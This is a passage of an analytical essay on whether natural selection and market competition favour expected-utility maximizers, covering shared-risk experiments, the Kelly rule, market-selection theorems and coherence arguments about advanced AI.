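The animal takes a seed over a nut, a nut over a shellfish, and a shellfish over a seed. It does so because its time is worth more where there are nuts. Eating a shellfish takes 8 minutes longer than eating a seed and brings 11 more units, so it is worthwhile only if the animal would otherwise gain less than about 1.4 units per minute (11/8). The animal gains about 1 unit per minute without nuts and about 2 with them.

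The inconsistency disappears once the description of each option includes the options that will follow it. The three tests take place in three different areas, and "a seed now, with nuts to follow" is a different option from "a seed now, with no nuts". In an area that has all three foods, the animal ranks seeds above nuts and nuts above shellfish, which is not circular. This redescription is also testable, because the handling times and food values determine exactly how plentiful nuts must be before the animal stops taking shellfish.

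An animal's condition can have the same effect as its surroundings. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* points out that an option's value depends on the chooser's state as well as on the option. If one test leaves an animal hungrier than another, its preferences may reverse between the tests simply because food is worth more to it when it is hungrier.

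Some inconsistencies probably remain after all these corrections. Houston, McNamara and Steer note in *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?*, also from 2007, that several rules may do well in the environment where they evolved but differ in a new one, such as a laboratory, where some may do very badly. If the forager's ancestors had always lived among nuts, it might keep choosing seeds over shellfish in a place without nuts. That would be a real mistake, but it would reduce the animal's food by only about 1.4 percent, so selection might take a long time to correct it.

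## Do people show the predicted attitudes to shared risk?

In the one experiment that tested the prediction directly, people took less risk when 30 others shared their luck. This agrees with the models in which shared risk slows growth, but the effect may be very small and could have other causes. People also randomize between options, as a type should when its members share a risk, but they do so even when their risks are private and randomizing loses them money.

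### From offspring to payoffs

Experimenters can pay people in money but not in offspring, so in the working paper *Are humans more averse to aggregate risk?*, Oprea and Robalino (2024) worked out what the growth models imply for consumption. Robalino also wrote a summary of the experiment with Robson.

Suppose that consuming more improves an individual's chances of having offspring, and that her luck is otherwise independent of everyone else's. Oprea and Robalino proved that if shared risk in offspring slows a type's growth, selection favors individuals who dislike correlation between their own consumption and other people's. If shared risk does not affect growth, selection favors indifference to this correlation, and if shared risk speeds growth, selection favors a preference for it.

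An individual is averse to correlation if she prefers her good and bad outcomes to coincide less often with other people's, holding each person's own chances fixed. Epstein and Tanny showed in 1980 that someone with a utility function over both outcomes is averse to correlation exactly when an extra unit is worth less to her the more others have. The individuals in Curry's model meet this condition because they care about their number of offspring relative to the average. Suppose a woman's number of offspring and the average of the others are each equally likely to be 2 or 4. Her number divided by the average is always 1 if the two rise and fall together. This ratio averages 1.125 if they are independent and 1.25 if they always move in opposite directions.

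### Thirty-one stacks and one laser

Oprea and Robalino adapted a task that Crosetto and Filippin introduced in 2013. A subject stacks between 0 and 50 boxes, and then a laser fires at a random height. She earns a fixed amount per box if the laser misses her stack and nothing if it hits. Each additional box raises the prize but makes a hit about two percentage points more likely. Average earnings are highest at 25 boxes, so a risk-neutral subject stacks 25 and a cautious one stacks fewer.

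Every subject did this task alone and also did one of three social versions:

- In the leader version, her choice sets the height of her own stack and of 30 other subjects' stacks. The laser fires at the same height for all 31, so they all earn the same amount or nothing.
- In the positive-correlation version, she sees the stacks that 30 others have chosen and decides only on her own. The same laser again fires at everyone.
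- The negative-correlation version is the same, except that her stack hangs from the ceiling. A low shot hits the others and a high one hits her.

The table shows the chances if she and the others have 20 boxes each. For comparison, the middle column is for the case where she has one laser and the others share a second one.

| Result | One laser, all stacks on the floor | Separate lasers | One laser, her stack on the ceiling |
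|---|---|---|---|
| She and the others win | 60% | 36% | 20% |
| Only she wins | 0% | 24% | 40% |
| Only the others win | 0% | 24% | 40% |
| Nobody wins | 40% | 16% | 0% |
| Her own chance of winning | 60% | 60% | 60% |

A subject's own chances are the same in every column, so a subject who cares only about her own payoff should stack the same number of boxes in every version, whatever her attitude to risk. Someone averse to correlation should stack fewer boxes in the first two social versions than when alone, and more in the third.

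Subjects stacked 19.5 boxes on average when alone, which is within the usual range for experiments on risk aversion. They took significantly less risk in the leader and positive-correlation versions. In the negative-correlation version they took slightly more, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Two of the three predictions therefore succeeded. The third result was in the predicted direction but inconclusive, because a significant change in one version and an insignificant change in the other do not show that the two changes differ. Robson and Robalino do not report the direct comparison between the positive and negative versions that would be needed to show this.

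### How large is the effect?

Robson and Robalino express the results as a utility function *x*<sup>*r*</sup>, where a lower exponent *r* means more caution. They report that the exponent is 0.738 in the private task and drops by 0.0118 in the leader version. They describe the drop as statistically significant and similar in size to the difference in risk aversion between men and women.

For someone who stacks about 19.5 boxes, a drop of 0.0118 is about a fifth of a box. Detecting this would take a very large experiment. If the change between tasks had a standard deviation of 5 boxes across subjects, the experiment would need about 2,500 subjects for an average change of a fifth of a box to be twice its standard error. A drop of 0.118 would be about two boxes, and 25 subjects would be enough. The decimal point may therefore be in the wrong place, but the printed figure could also be correct.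 Robson and Robalino don't report the number of subjects or the standard errors.

The exponent of 0.738 is also puzzling, because a subject who stacks exactly 19.5 boxes has an exponent of about 0.63. It may be the average of the subjects' individual exponents, which would be higher because the exponent rises increasingly fast with the number of boxes. In any case, the direction of the effect is better supported than its size.

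The growth models do not predict how large the effect should be in a laboratory. Suppose each box pays $1 and a person's number of offspring is proportional to her total resources, including her winnings. If risk is private, the favored type stacks 25 boxes. If the whole type shares one laser, it should maximize the expected logarithm of its total resources. Its members then stack about 13 boxes if each starts with $1, but almost 25 if each starts with $1,000. Nobody knows which starting amount, if any, matches how people evolved to treat small sums.

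### From a small group to a population

Thirty-one people are few in a large population, so sharing luck with them hardly affects a type's growth. If 10,000 people were divided into groups of 31 and each group shared one coin flip, growth would fall by only about 0.3 percent as much as it would if one flip decided for everyone. Robson and Robalino accept this point. They suggest that selection may have favored a rule of thumb against sharing luck with many people, and that people now apply the rule to small groups too.

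The suggestion is plausible. Robson and Robalino estimate that hunter-gatherer groups typically had around 30 members. If everyone in such a group went hungry at once, the cause was often something like a drought, which would have affected neighboring groups too. But no one has shown that people acquired the rule this way, and the laboratory subjects shared a laser with strangers.

Sharing food could also have made people averse to correlated luck. Suppose two hunters each have an even chance of finding 4 units of food or none, and their number of offspring is the square root of the food they eat. If they always succeed or fail together, each has one offspring on average. If their luck is independent and they share what they find, each has about 1.21 on average, because when one fails, the other can often help.

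This advantage does not depend on how growth factors multiply across generations, so it would exist even in Robatto and Szentes's model of continuous breeding, where shared changes in birth rates are harmless in themselves. An aversion to shared luck is therefore weaker evidence for a particular model of population growth than it first appears.

### Responsibility, imitation and comparison

Subjects in the leader version may have been careful because they were risking other people's earnings. Chakravarty, Harrison and colleagues (2005), in *Are You Risk Averse Over Other People's Money?*, found that people's attitude to risk changes when an anonymous stranger bears the consequences. The leader version cannot separate this effect from an aversion to shared luck. In the positive-correlation version, nobody else's earnings depended on the subject's choice, and subjects still took less risk than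 they did alone, so responsibility for others can't be the whole explanation.

Subjects in the positive-correlation version could see the other stacks, though, and may have copied them, which would lower the average if those stacks were low. The negative-correlation version partly controls for this, since subjects there also saw other people's stacks but did not become more cautious. The control is imperfect because matching another stack's height is easier when both stand on the floor. A better control would keep all the stacks on the floor and give each its own laser.

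Social comparison could lead people to take more or less risk in the positive-correlation version. Someone who mainly hates losing when others win would want her luck to match theirs, so she should take more. Someone who values an extra dollar more when others have little should take less, as subjects did. But such a person is averse to correlation by Epstein and Tanny's definition, so her concern with comparison could itself be the form taken by the attitude that natural selection favors. The experiment can't show whether people inherit this concern or learn it.

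### Guessing the next picture

Bet-hedging theory also predicts that a type facing shared weather will generally randomize more when a mistake leaves no offspring than when it only reduces their number. *To maximize or randomize?* tested whether people's guesses follow this pattern.

In the experiment, 82 volunteers at MIT each guessed 200 times which of two film stars' pictures would appear next. One picture appeared 70 percent of the time, but the volunteers did not know the odds. A correct guess earned two virtual dollars, each worth five cents. A wrong guess earned nothing for some volunteers and one virtual dollar for others.

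If these payoffs were offspring and everyone faced the same picture, natural selection would favor a type that chose the likelier picture 70 percent of the time when a mistake produced no offspring, and always when a mistake still produced one. But each subject's outcomes were independent of everyone else's, so always choosing the likelier picture gave the highest average earnings under both payoffs.

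The researchers excluded seven subjects who paid too little attention in a simple control game. Of the remaining 75, the median subject guessed correctly 129 times. Always choosing the more likely picture would give 140 correct guesses on average, and strict matching would give 116. Someone who chose the more likely picture about 86 percent of the time would average 129, so the median subject was roughly halfway between matching and maximizing. The researchers call their results strong evidence for probability matching, but this median suggests a considerably milder tendency to match.

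Subjects also had little incentive to do better. Strict matching would have cost a subject an average of $2.40 compared with always choosing the more likely picture if mistakes earned nothing, and $1.20 otherwise. The median subject lost about half as much, out of total earnings of about $20.

The researchers ignored the first 50 guesses to allow for learning, then compared the two kinds of payoff. As predicted, subjects randomized more when mistakes earned nothing. The difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.022 in a one-sided test) after a correction for the similarity among each person's guesses, which was so strong that 150 guesses by one person carried only about as much information as nine independent ones.

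The researchers also estimated the effect while controlling for personal characteristics such as age, income and investing experience. When mistakes still earned something, for example, the effect was equivalent to raising the frequency of the likelier choice from 80 to 86 percent. The evolutionary model predicts a rise from 70 to 100 percent.

Subjects randomized more in the condition where a mistake cost them twice as much. If they had been careless about small sums, they should have randomized less there. But earning nothing after a wrong guess might also make people more inclined to switch or to search for a pattern.

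Searching for patterns seems to have been an important reason why subjects randomized. Forty-four percent said they had found a pattern, although the pictures appeared at random. These subjects randomized more than the others, and the difference was larger than the effect of the payoffs. Subjects who had taken classes in probability and statistics also randomized more. The researchers think these subjects may have been trying to beat the game.

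The model also predicts randomizing only if the payoffs are almost everything a person has. If each guess is one generation and the number of offspring is proportional to total resources, the favored type always chooses the likelier picture when everyone starts with more than 7.5 cents, even if mistakes earn nothing. The subjects received $5 for taking part. For the evolutionary explanation to work, they must have treated each guess by itself, using a habit from situations where much more was at stake.

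The experiment shows that payoffs affect how much people randomize. It had no version in which all the subjects faced the same pictures, so it cannot test whether sharing risk also affects this or whether such a habit came from shared risks.

### Mistakes that look like preferences

Cautious choices in a laboratory may reflect difficulty in evaluating gambles rather than a dislike of risk. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under risk are decisions under complexity*, compared how people value lotteries with how they value guaranteed payments described like lotteries. For example, if ten of a hundred boxes contain $25 and the rest are empty, the lottery pays the contents of one box drawn at random, while the riskless version pays the average of all hundred boxes, which is $2.50. Oprea found that the classic anomalies, such as apparent overweighting of small probabilities, also appeared in the riskless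 tasks, often just as strongly. People who showed them in one task tended to show them in the other.

This makes it hard to interpret the 19.5 boxes that subjects stacked alone. They may have stacked fewer than 25 because they disliked risk, or because they had trouble combining the prize with the chance of winning it. Robson and Robalino mention Oprea's suggestion that experiments on risk aversion may measure this kind of difficulty instead.

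The difference between the private and social tasks is less vulnerable. The prize and the chance of winning depend on the number of boxes in the same way in both tasks, so a subject who makes the same mistake in both will still choose the same number. The more crowded social screens could cause additional mistakes, but the negative-correlation screen is just as crowded and did not lead to more caution. Oprea's finding is a more serious problem for the evolutionary explanation of matching, because subjects who saw false patterns had an obvious reason to randomize by mistake.

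Research on investors raises a different doubt, about whether people notice correlation at all. Suppose two assets each pay $100 or nothing. Holding half of each guarantees $50 if exactly one of them always pays, but gives no protection if either both pay or neither does. In experiments on portfolio choice, Eyster and Weizsäcker found that people largely ignored such differences in correlation. Weber, Laudenbach and Ungeheuer, in *How to Alleviate Correlation Neglect*, confirmed this for participants who read a description of the probabilities. When participants sampled the returns themselves, they took the correlation into account as the standard theory of investment recommends.

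People's responses in the laser task are compatible with the evidence that they overlook correlations affecting their own wealth, even though the correlation in the laser task affects only whether others win or lose with them. This is because the task makes the correlation easy to see, with one shot hitting or missing many stacks. Together, the results suggest that people may react to a shared risk they have seen or experienced, such as a drought, but overlook one they know only from a description, such as a clause about flooding in an insurance policy.

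### Which model of reproduction fits best?

The results of the laser experiment fit models in which shared risk slows growth better than they fit the simplest model of continuous breeding, which predicts indifference. They don't distinguish among the models in which shared risk slows growth, because separate generations, a delay before breeding and sudden disasters can all produce an aversion to shared risk. Comparing people of different ages could provide a further test, because Robson and Samuelson's models predict that attitudes to shared risk change over a person's life. Robson and Robalino call for experiments on this.

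They describe the existing results as empirical validation of the prediction. That seems too strong, since the results come from one working paper, the effect size is uncertain, and nobody seems to have replicated the finding yet. The experiment is reasonable evidence that people dislike sharing bad luck, but only weak evidence about why, since a history of sharing food could have produced the same dislike. The matching experiment adds little, because its subjects never shared a risk.

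## Does competition for wealth favor expected-utility maximizers?

Competition for wealth favors some expected-utility maximizers and ruins others. In models of market selection, traders replace types, and shares of total wealth replace population shares. If all traders save the same fraction of their wealth, those who maximize the expected logarithm of wealth eventually hold almost all of it. If traders choose how much to save and can bet on every event, survival usually depends on patience and accurate beliefs rather than attitudes to risk.

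Economists first used the idea that competition selects for maximizers to defend their assumptions about firms. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that firms lose resources if they fail to maximize profits, so economists can treat the survivors as maximizers. Armen Alchian had made a weaker claim in 1950, that a firm only has to do better than its actual competitors to survive.

### The Kelly rule

Suppose a gambler can repeatedly bet any part of her wealth, at even money, on a coin that lands in her favor 60 percent of the time. If she always stakes a fraction *f*, a win multiplies her wealth by 1 + *f* and a loss multiplies it by 1 − *f*. These factors multiply over rounds, just as a type's growth factors do under shared risk, so her long-run growth rate is

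0.6 ln(1 + *f*) + 0.4 ln(1 − *f*).

The growth rate is highest when 0.6/(1 + *f*) = 0.4/(1 − *f*), which gives *f* = 0.2. Betting the fraction that maximizes the growth rate is called the Kelly rule, which John Kelly published in 1956.

| Stake | Growth of expected wealth per round | Long-run growth per round | $100 after 60 wins and 40 losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 1.5% | $450 |
| 20% | 4% | 2.0% | $749 |
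| 40% | 8% | −0.2% | $78 |
| 60% | 12% | −8.1% | $0.02 |
| 100% | 20% | Ruin | $0 |

A gambler with linear utility values every additional dollar equally, so she tries to maximize her expected wealth, which she does by staking everything in every round. After ten rounds, her expected wealth is more than six times what she started with, but she has only a 0.6 percent chance of having any money left. She still satisfies every axiom of expected utility theory. To her, the small chance of having 1,024 times her original wealth makes up for almost certainly losing everything.

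The Kelly rule corresponds to logarithmic utility. Other utility functions also lead to slower growth. If her utility is the square root of her wealth, she stakes about 38 percent and her wealth grows by only 0.1 percent per round. If it is minus the reciprocal of her wealth, she stakes about 10 percent, less than under the Kelly rule, and her wealth grows by 1.5 percent per round.

Firms can fail in a similar way. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley 2007) describes a model by Dutta and Radner in which firms maximize the expected discounted value of their dividends. Such a firm keeps only a limited reserve and pays out the rest, so a long enough run of losses eventually bankrupts it.

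### When everyone saves the same fraction

In a market, the odds depend on what other traders do. Blume and Easley's 1992 paper *Evolution and Market Behavior* studied traders who buy claims that each pay out in only one state of the world. Suppose good and bad years are equally common, and the economy produces four times as much in a good year as in a bad one. Every trader saves the same fraction of her wealth and divides those savings between claims on a good year and a bad year.

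A trader with logarithmic utility and correct beliefs puts half her savings into each kind of claim, whatever the prices. The calculation is the same as the one for probability matching, which was best for a type when the wrong action left no offspring. If such traders hold nearly all the wealth, total spending on the two kinds of claim is about equal. There are four times as many good-year claims, so each costs about a quarter as much as a bad-year claim.

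Suppose another trader also has correct beliefs but maximizes the expected square root of her wealth next year. Good-year claims are cheap enough that she puts 80 percent of her savings into them. Relative to the logarithmic traders' wealth, hers is multiplied by 1.6 after a good year and by 0.4 after a bad one, so it shrinks by 20 percent a year in the long run. After twenty typical years, her share of total wealth is about 1 percent of what it was. A logarithmic trader who wrongly believed that 60 percent of years are good would lose only about 2 percent a year in this market.

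Blume and Easley proved that when all traders save at the same rate, a trader with logarithmic utility and correct beliefs eventually holds all the wealth, provided that nobody else uses an equally good rule. Under these conditions, selection favors logarithmic utility in particular. It can eliminate other expected-utility maximizers with correct beliefs, sometimes in favor of traders whose rules are not rational.

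### When traders choose how much to save

Logarithmic utility usually loses its advantage if traders can also choose how much to save. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents Able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, showed that in this case, among equally patient traders, those who predict accurately prosper most. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended the result to a broad class of economies with complete markets, in which traders can buy claims on every possible event.

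Each trader in these models discounts utility *t* periods ahead by a factor β<sup>*t*</sup>, where a higher β means more patience. She buys claims on each possible history until her discounted marginal utility, weighted by the probability she gives that history, is proportional to the price. Marginal utility, *u*′(*c*), is the value to her of a little more consumption when she already consumes *c*. All traders face the same prices, so for any two traders *i* and *j*

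*u*<sub>*i*</sub>′(*c*<sub>*i*</sub>)/*u*<sub>*j*</sub>′(*c*<sub>*j*</sub>) = *k* × (β<sub>*j*</sub>/β<sub>*i*</sub>)<sup>*t*</sup> × (*P*<sub>*j*</sub>/*P*<sub>*i*</sub>),

where *k* is a constant and the *P*s are the probabilities they gave to the history that actually occurred. If trader *i* is less patient, or gave that history a much lower probability, the right side grows without limit. Total output is bounded, so trader *j*'s marginal utility cannot fall to zero. Trader *i*'s must therefore rise without limit, which means that her consumption shrinks toward nothing.

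The right side does not contain the utility functions, so attitudes to risk do not decide who survives. If the states are independent over time, the outcome depends on what Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, call a survival index:

ln β − Σ *p* ln(*p*/*b*).

Here *p* is the true probability of each state and *b* is the trader's belief. The sum is again a relative entropy, which is zero only if her beliefs are correct. A trader whose index is below the highest one disappears. For example, a trader who thinks a coin lands heads 70 percent of the time when the true probability is 60 percent has a relative entropy of 0.023. If her β is 0.98, she outlasts a trader with correct beliefs and a β of 0.95. The second trader would need a β of about 0.958 to survive.

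The square-root trader now survives alongside equally patient logarithmic traders. According to the equation, her consumption is always proportional to the square of theirs, so it varies more but has no downward trend. She makes up for her riskier investments by saving more in bad years. If β is 0.9 and the logarithmic traders hold nearly all the wealth, she consumes about 15 percent of her wealth in a good year and 4 percent in a bad one, while they always consume 10 percent.

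This result depends on the economy's size staying within bounds. If output keeps growing, the square-root trader's consumption still rises with the square of the others', so she eventually consumes almost everything. If output keeps shrinking, she ends up with almost nothing. Blume and Easley point out that the same would happen without risk, because the curvature of a utility function also determines how willing a trader is to postpone consumption.

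Incomplete markets can reverse the advantage of accurate beliefs. In one of Blume and Easley's examples, two traders can save only by buying a single asset that doubles their money. One wrongly believes that it will triple his money. With the utility function they share, the optimist saves three eighths of his wealth and the other trader saves a quarter of hers. Both earn the same return, so the ratio of his wealth to hers grows by half each period. Ten periods after they held equal amounts, the trader with correct beliefs has less than 2 percent of their combined wealth. She would win if she could bet against his forecast, but the market has no asset that would let her do so. But Sandroni found that selection favors log-utility traders with correct beliefs even in incomplete markets.

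### Traders who do not maximize expected utility

Most of these results compare expected-utility maximizers with one another, so they provide little evidence about whether markets eliminate everyone else. Blume and Easley describe a study by Condie (2008) that mixes expected-utility traders with ambiguity-averse ones, who judge each portfolio by the least favorable probabilities in a range. If total output varies and the true probabilities lie inside that range, the ambiguity-averse traders disappear when they compete with expected-utility traders who have correct beliefs. If total output is constant, they can survive by avoiding risk, but they have no effect on prices in the long run.

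In biology, shared uncertainty made ambiguity aversion an advantage for a type. In Condie's model, by contrast, ambiguity-averse traders either give up the return for bearing the shared risk or bear it as if they had wrong beliefs.

Borovička (2020), in *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs under Recursive Preferences*, studied recursive preferences, which depart from expected utility in a different way. Discounted expected utility uses one curve to describe both a trader's dislike of risk and her reluctance to shift consumption over time. Recursive preferences separate the two, and a trader with such preferences may also care when she learns an outcome, as well as how likely it is. Borovička found that traders with these preferences and wrong beliefs can survive, or even end up with nearly all the wealth, for many plausible combinations of the two attitudes.

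The formulas in QuantEcon's *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences*, a lecture on Borovička's model, show how. Suppose output growth has a standard deviation of 2 percent a year, and one of two traders overestimates that growth by 0.2 percentage points. Both have a risk-aversion coefficient of 5 and a coefficient of 1.5 for reluctance to shift consumption over time. If the optimist is nearly broke, she borrows to hold twice her wealth in the risky asset. Compared with the other trader, she gains 0.20 percentage points of annual wealth growth from the higher return, but loses 0.06 to volatility and 0.10 because she saves less. Her wealth therefore grows 0.04 points a year faster than his, and she recovers.

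If the trader with correct beliefs is nearly broke instead, the optimist has raised the price of the risky asset so far that it earns no more on average than a safe one. The trader with correct beliefs avoids it, his wealth grows about 0.05 points faster than the optimist's, and neither trader is driven out of the market.

If the two coefficients were equal, these preferences would reduce to discounted expected utility and the optimist would eventually disappear, though this could take a very long time. If the two traders start out equal, the one with correct beliefs has only a 76 percent chance of being ahead after 200 years and a 94 percent chance after 1,000. Both traders have the same preferences and differ only in their beliefs, so the model does not show that recursive preferences beat expected utility.

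### Why the same bet can ruin traders and enlarge a type

Suppose each of a thousand traders repeatedly stakes everything on her own coin, which lands in her favor 60 percent of the time. After 20 rounds, the chance that any of them has money left is under 4 percent. Suppose instead that each of a thousand animals independently has two offspring with probability 0.6 and none otherwise. The population grows by about 20 percent per generation, to roughly 38,000 after 20 generations.

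A trader who wins bets her whole fortune on the next toss of one coin, while an animal's two offspring each have their own coin. Private luck therefore averages out across a type but not across a trader's dollars. Her dollars are like members of a type who all share the same risk, so her wealth grows fastest with logarithmic utility even if her luck is independent of everyone else's. If the thousand traders pooled their money after each round and divided it equally among their coins, the pool would grow by about 20 percent per round, as the type does.

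De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann (1991) suggested that overconfident traders could prosper as a group even though each one eventually fails, because their private luck would average out and a few winners would hold an increasing share of total wealth. Blume and Easley used a similar point to reply that this works only if there are infinitely many traders. In Blume and Easley's model, with any fixed number of traders, every overconfident trader's share shrinks toward zero, so the group's share does too.

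Traders also do not reproduce. When a trader gets richer, she manages more money with her rule, but nobody inherits the rule and the number of people who follow it stays the same. Imitation could spread a successful rule, but these models leave it out. Blume and Easley call their models "distinctly not biological" and say that the analogy with biology is weakest when it comes to finding something like genetic inheritance.

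### Should growth over time replace utility?

In *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics*, Peters (2019) proposed replacing expected utility with the growth of wealth over time. His main example is a coin toss that raises a person's wealth by 50 percent on heads and lowers it by 40 percent on tails. Expected wealth rises by 5 percent per toss, but after one head and one tail the person has 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of their original wealth, a loss of about 5 percent per toss. Wealth is non-ergodic here, meaning that its average over all outcomes differs from what happens to one person over time.

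Peters argues that people who turn down this gamble may want their wealth to grow, and need not have a psychological dislike of risk. Maximizing growth looks like maximizing expected logarithmic utility if gambles multiply wealth, and expected linear utility if they add or subtract fixed sums. He objects that the average in expected utility theory would make sense only for someone who could pool her results with those of copies of herself in parallel universes.

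Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020) replied to Peters's article in the same journal, *Nature Physics*. According to the Tinbergen Institute's *Views of fellows Peter Wakker and Tong Wang on the ergodicity problem* (2020), the reply shows that Peters's work rests entirely on elementary misunderstandings. *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience* (2023) interprets Peters as recommending that investors maximize growth, and notes that this idea is older than the standard economic theory of investing over time. Peters credits Kelly with the basic observation.

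The arithmetic of Peters's example is correct, but his objection to averaging is not convincing. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem derives the average from conditions on one person's preferences, without assuming that she can pool her results with anyone or that outcomes average out over time. Expected-utility theory also allows for people with good reasons not to maximize growth. Someone who will need all her savings next year may sensibly stake less than she would under the Kelly rule, and a theory based only on long-run growth can't explain why.

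Peters predicts that the same person will act more cautiously when gambles multiply her wealth than when they add fixed sums. Researchers in Copenhagen led by Oliver Hulme tested this by giving participants about $150 and 312 choices in each setting. Peters thought a change between the settings would count against expected utility theory, and called the group's progress very promising. But a person whose utility depends on her final wealth also has reason to consider whether later stakes will grow with her winnings, so such a change would not by itself refute the theory.

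## Does strong optimization pressure produce coherent maximizers?

Strong optimization pressure produces coherent maximizers if we count the type as the maximizer and selection has enough time under stable conditions. It does not generally produce individuals who maximize expected utility over their own outcomes. When individuals share a risk, selection can eliminate individuals who do this and keep others who violate the expected-utility axioms.

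### The argument and its versions

Many people who write about advanced AI expect it to maximize expected utility. The evolutionary version of their reasoning has two premises:

1. Selection removes costly behavior.
2. Violating the axioms of expected utility is costly.

If both are true, strong enough selection should leave only individuals who choose as if they were maximizing expected utility.

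Yudkowsky (2017) defends the second premise in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. He imagines a hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as possible with a fixed budget. If the administrator spends $1,000,000 on a liver transplant that saves one life but turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three, he could have saved more lives with the same money. Apart from complications with very large purchases, he can avoid such waste only by acting as if a life had a consistent price. Yudkowsky concludes that a sufficiently advanced AI would by default look to us like an expected-utility maximizer. Perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but the remaining mistakes might be too subtle for people to notice.

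Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that agents face pressure of unknown strength to become coherent. An incoherent agent might notice its own waste and reform, its makers might correct it, or more coherent rivals might outcompete it. In her example, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades it to $7 for extra morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for something no better than the original membership, so anyone who selects programs by their results has a reason to replace this one. But Grace points out that the pressure has not made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years, since people still switch in Allais's example.

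She was replying to Rohin Shah's objection that any behavior maximizes some utility function. For example, a creature that twitches on the ground maximizes a function that assigns 1 to exactly those twitches and 0 to everything else. Grace answers that the pressure acts on the preferences a creature actually has, and twitching may frustrate those preferences. The research organization AI Impacts adds, in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, that coherence arguments don't apply to something without such preferences. In the growth models, a type that twitches instead of feeding will shrink, whatever utility function we attribute to it.

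Wentworth's *Selection Theorems* (2021) proposed a research program to make such arguments precise. A selection theorem is a result about which kinds of agents natural selection, machine-learning training or economic competition will favor in a wide range of environments. Wentworth counts the coherence arguments and the Kelly rule as examples, and Robson's growth formula also fits the definition. He thinks the existing coherence theorems rely on assumptions too strong for real agents. Many assume, for example, that no internal state affects an agent's preferences, but hunger changes what an animal prefers.

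### Costly to whom?

In the growth models, behavior harms a type if it lowers the type's long-run growth rate. By that measure, the second premise is false when outcomes are an individual's own offspring. In the example with 70 percent wet years, individuals who always choose A satisfy every axiom over their own offspring, but they lose to a type that chooses A five times in six and violates independence. Satisfying the axioms does not guarantee survival in markets either, as the gambler who staked everything on each coin toss showed.

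Yudkowsky argues that violating independence must cost the individual something. In his example, a coin toss decides whether a person gets to play a game with a switch. Position A brings $1 million, and position B brings a 90 percent chance of $5 million. The switch starts at A. Before the toss, A offers a 50 percent chance of $1 million and B offers a 45 percent chance of $5 million, so someone with Allais's preferences pays a penny to move the switch to B. If the toss goes her way, she prefers the certain million and pays another penny to move the switch back.

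The animal that had to choose an active or a thrifty body before it found food has the same pattern of preferences, but it would not pay twice, because it keeps to its plan. Yudkowsky allows that certainty can be valuable to someone who needs to plan, and says expected utility theory can account for this. He excludes that benefit from his example by giving the person only a minute before the game. His argument therefore applies to violations that do not come from preparation or shared risk, and people in a laboratory may well commit such violations.

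A defender of the selection argument can reply to the wet-and-dry example that coherence matters only at the level of the lineage. Selection compares types, and the winning type satisfies every axiom if we treat growth factors as its outcomes and their logarithm as its utility.

The reply is mathematically correct, but it weakens the prediction people usually use the argument to make, that an individual AI system will pursue some goal consistently, even in new situations. The growth models imply only that the choices of a type's members add up to the fastest-growing mixture. One member may choose A and another B under identical conditions, and neither needs to aim at the type's growth. If each member's offspring are measured against the population average, the individuals are coherent again, but they are indifferent between A and B.

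The argument therefore conflates two conclusions. The first is that selection favors whatever has the highest long-run growth rate, which holds in every growth model because it is close to a definition of selection. The second, much stronger conclusion is that selection favors individuals who maximize expected utility over their own outcomes. This holds in the basic model with private risk, but it can fail when the whole population shares a risk such as the weather.

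### Averaging by multiplication

Scott Garrabrant, who works on the theory of rational agents, thinks a rational agent need not satisfy the independence axiom. He defends what he calls geometric rationality, in which an agent may have several utility functions with different weights. The agent calculates an option's expected utility under each function, then combines the results with a weighted geometric mean. If there is only one function, this is ordinary expected-utility maximization.

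With weights *P*(*U*), the agent chooses the option with the highest

Σ *P*(*U*) ln E[*U*].

The growth formula for shared risk has the same form, with a shared state in place of each utility function. In the wet-and-dry example, the two functions are the number of offspring in a wet year, weighted 0.7, and the number in a dry year, weighted 0.3. The favored type is therefore geometrically rational. It randomizes because, as Garrabrant explains, a mixture can have a higher geometric mean than any of its parts, though never a higher expected utility than the best of them.

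Garrabrant's own example is a married couple, Alice and Bob, who are deciding where to live. Bob may get a job offer in California, and otherwise they will move to Atlanta or Boston. Suppose they give equal weight to these utilities:

| Place | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 3 | 1 |
| Boston | 2 | 3 |
| California | 2 | 10 |

With equal weights, the couple can compare the products of their utilities. If California is out of the question, Boston beats Atlanta by 2 × 3 = 6 to 3 × 1 = 3. But suppose there is an 80 percent chance of the offer, which they would accept. Planning on Atlanta otherwise gives Alice an expected utility of 2.2 and Bob 8.2, for a product of about 18.0. Planning on Boston gives them 2 and 8.6, for a product of 17.2. They plan on Atlanta because Bob already does so well if the offer comes.

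This reversal violates independence. Garrabrant argues that a trader could not sell them Atlanta before the news and Boston after it, because they would keep to their plan. If the offer does not come, they still take into account how well Bob would have done in California. The favored type in the Ellsberg example likewise considers what a yellow ball would have brought.

The comparison also shows a weakness in geometric rationality as a general theory. If we add 10 to each of Alice's utilities, the plan with Boston wins by 103.2 to about 100.0, and the reversal disappears, whereas adding a constant to a utility function changes nothing in expected utility theory. Garrabrant's theory needs a meaningful zero for each function, and he admits he has no account of where it comes from. In biology, zero is meaningful because a type with no offspring is extinct.

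Garrabrant suggests that natural selection may have inclined people toward geometric rationality, but he calls his case far from sound. He also considers an agent that cares about a huge total but controls only a tiny part of it. The logarithm is nearly straight over such a small range, so the agent should maximize the ordinary average. This is why the logarithm disappeared from the calculation for one member of a large type. He replies that this exception may not apply if many similar agents make the same decision together, just as it does not apply when a whole type changes its rule.

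### Exploitation and incomplete preferences

Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) criticizes the second premise without relying on shared risk. It argues that no one has proved that an agent must maximize expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if some available alternative is better in at least one respect the agent cares about and worse in none.

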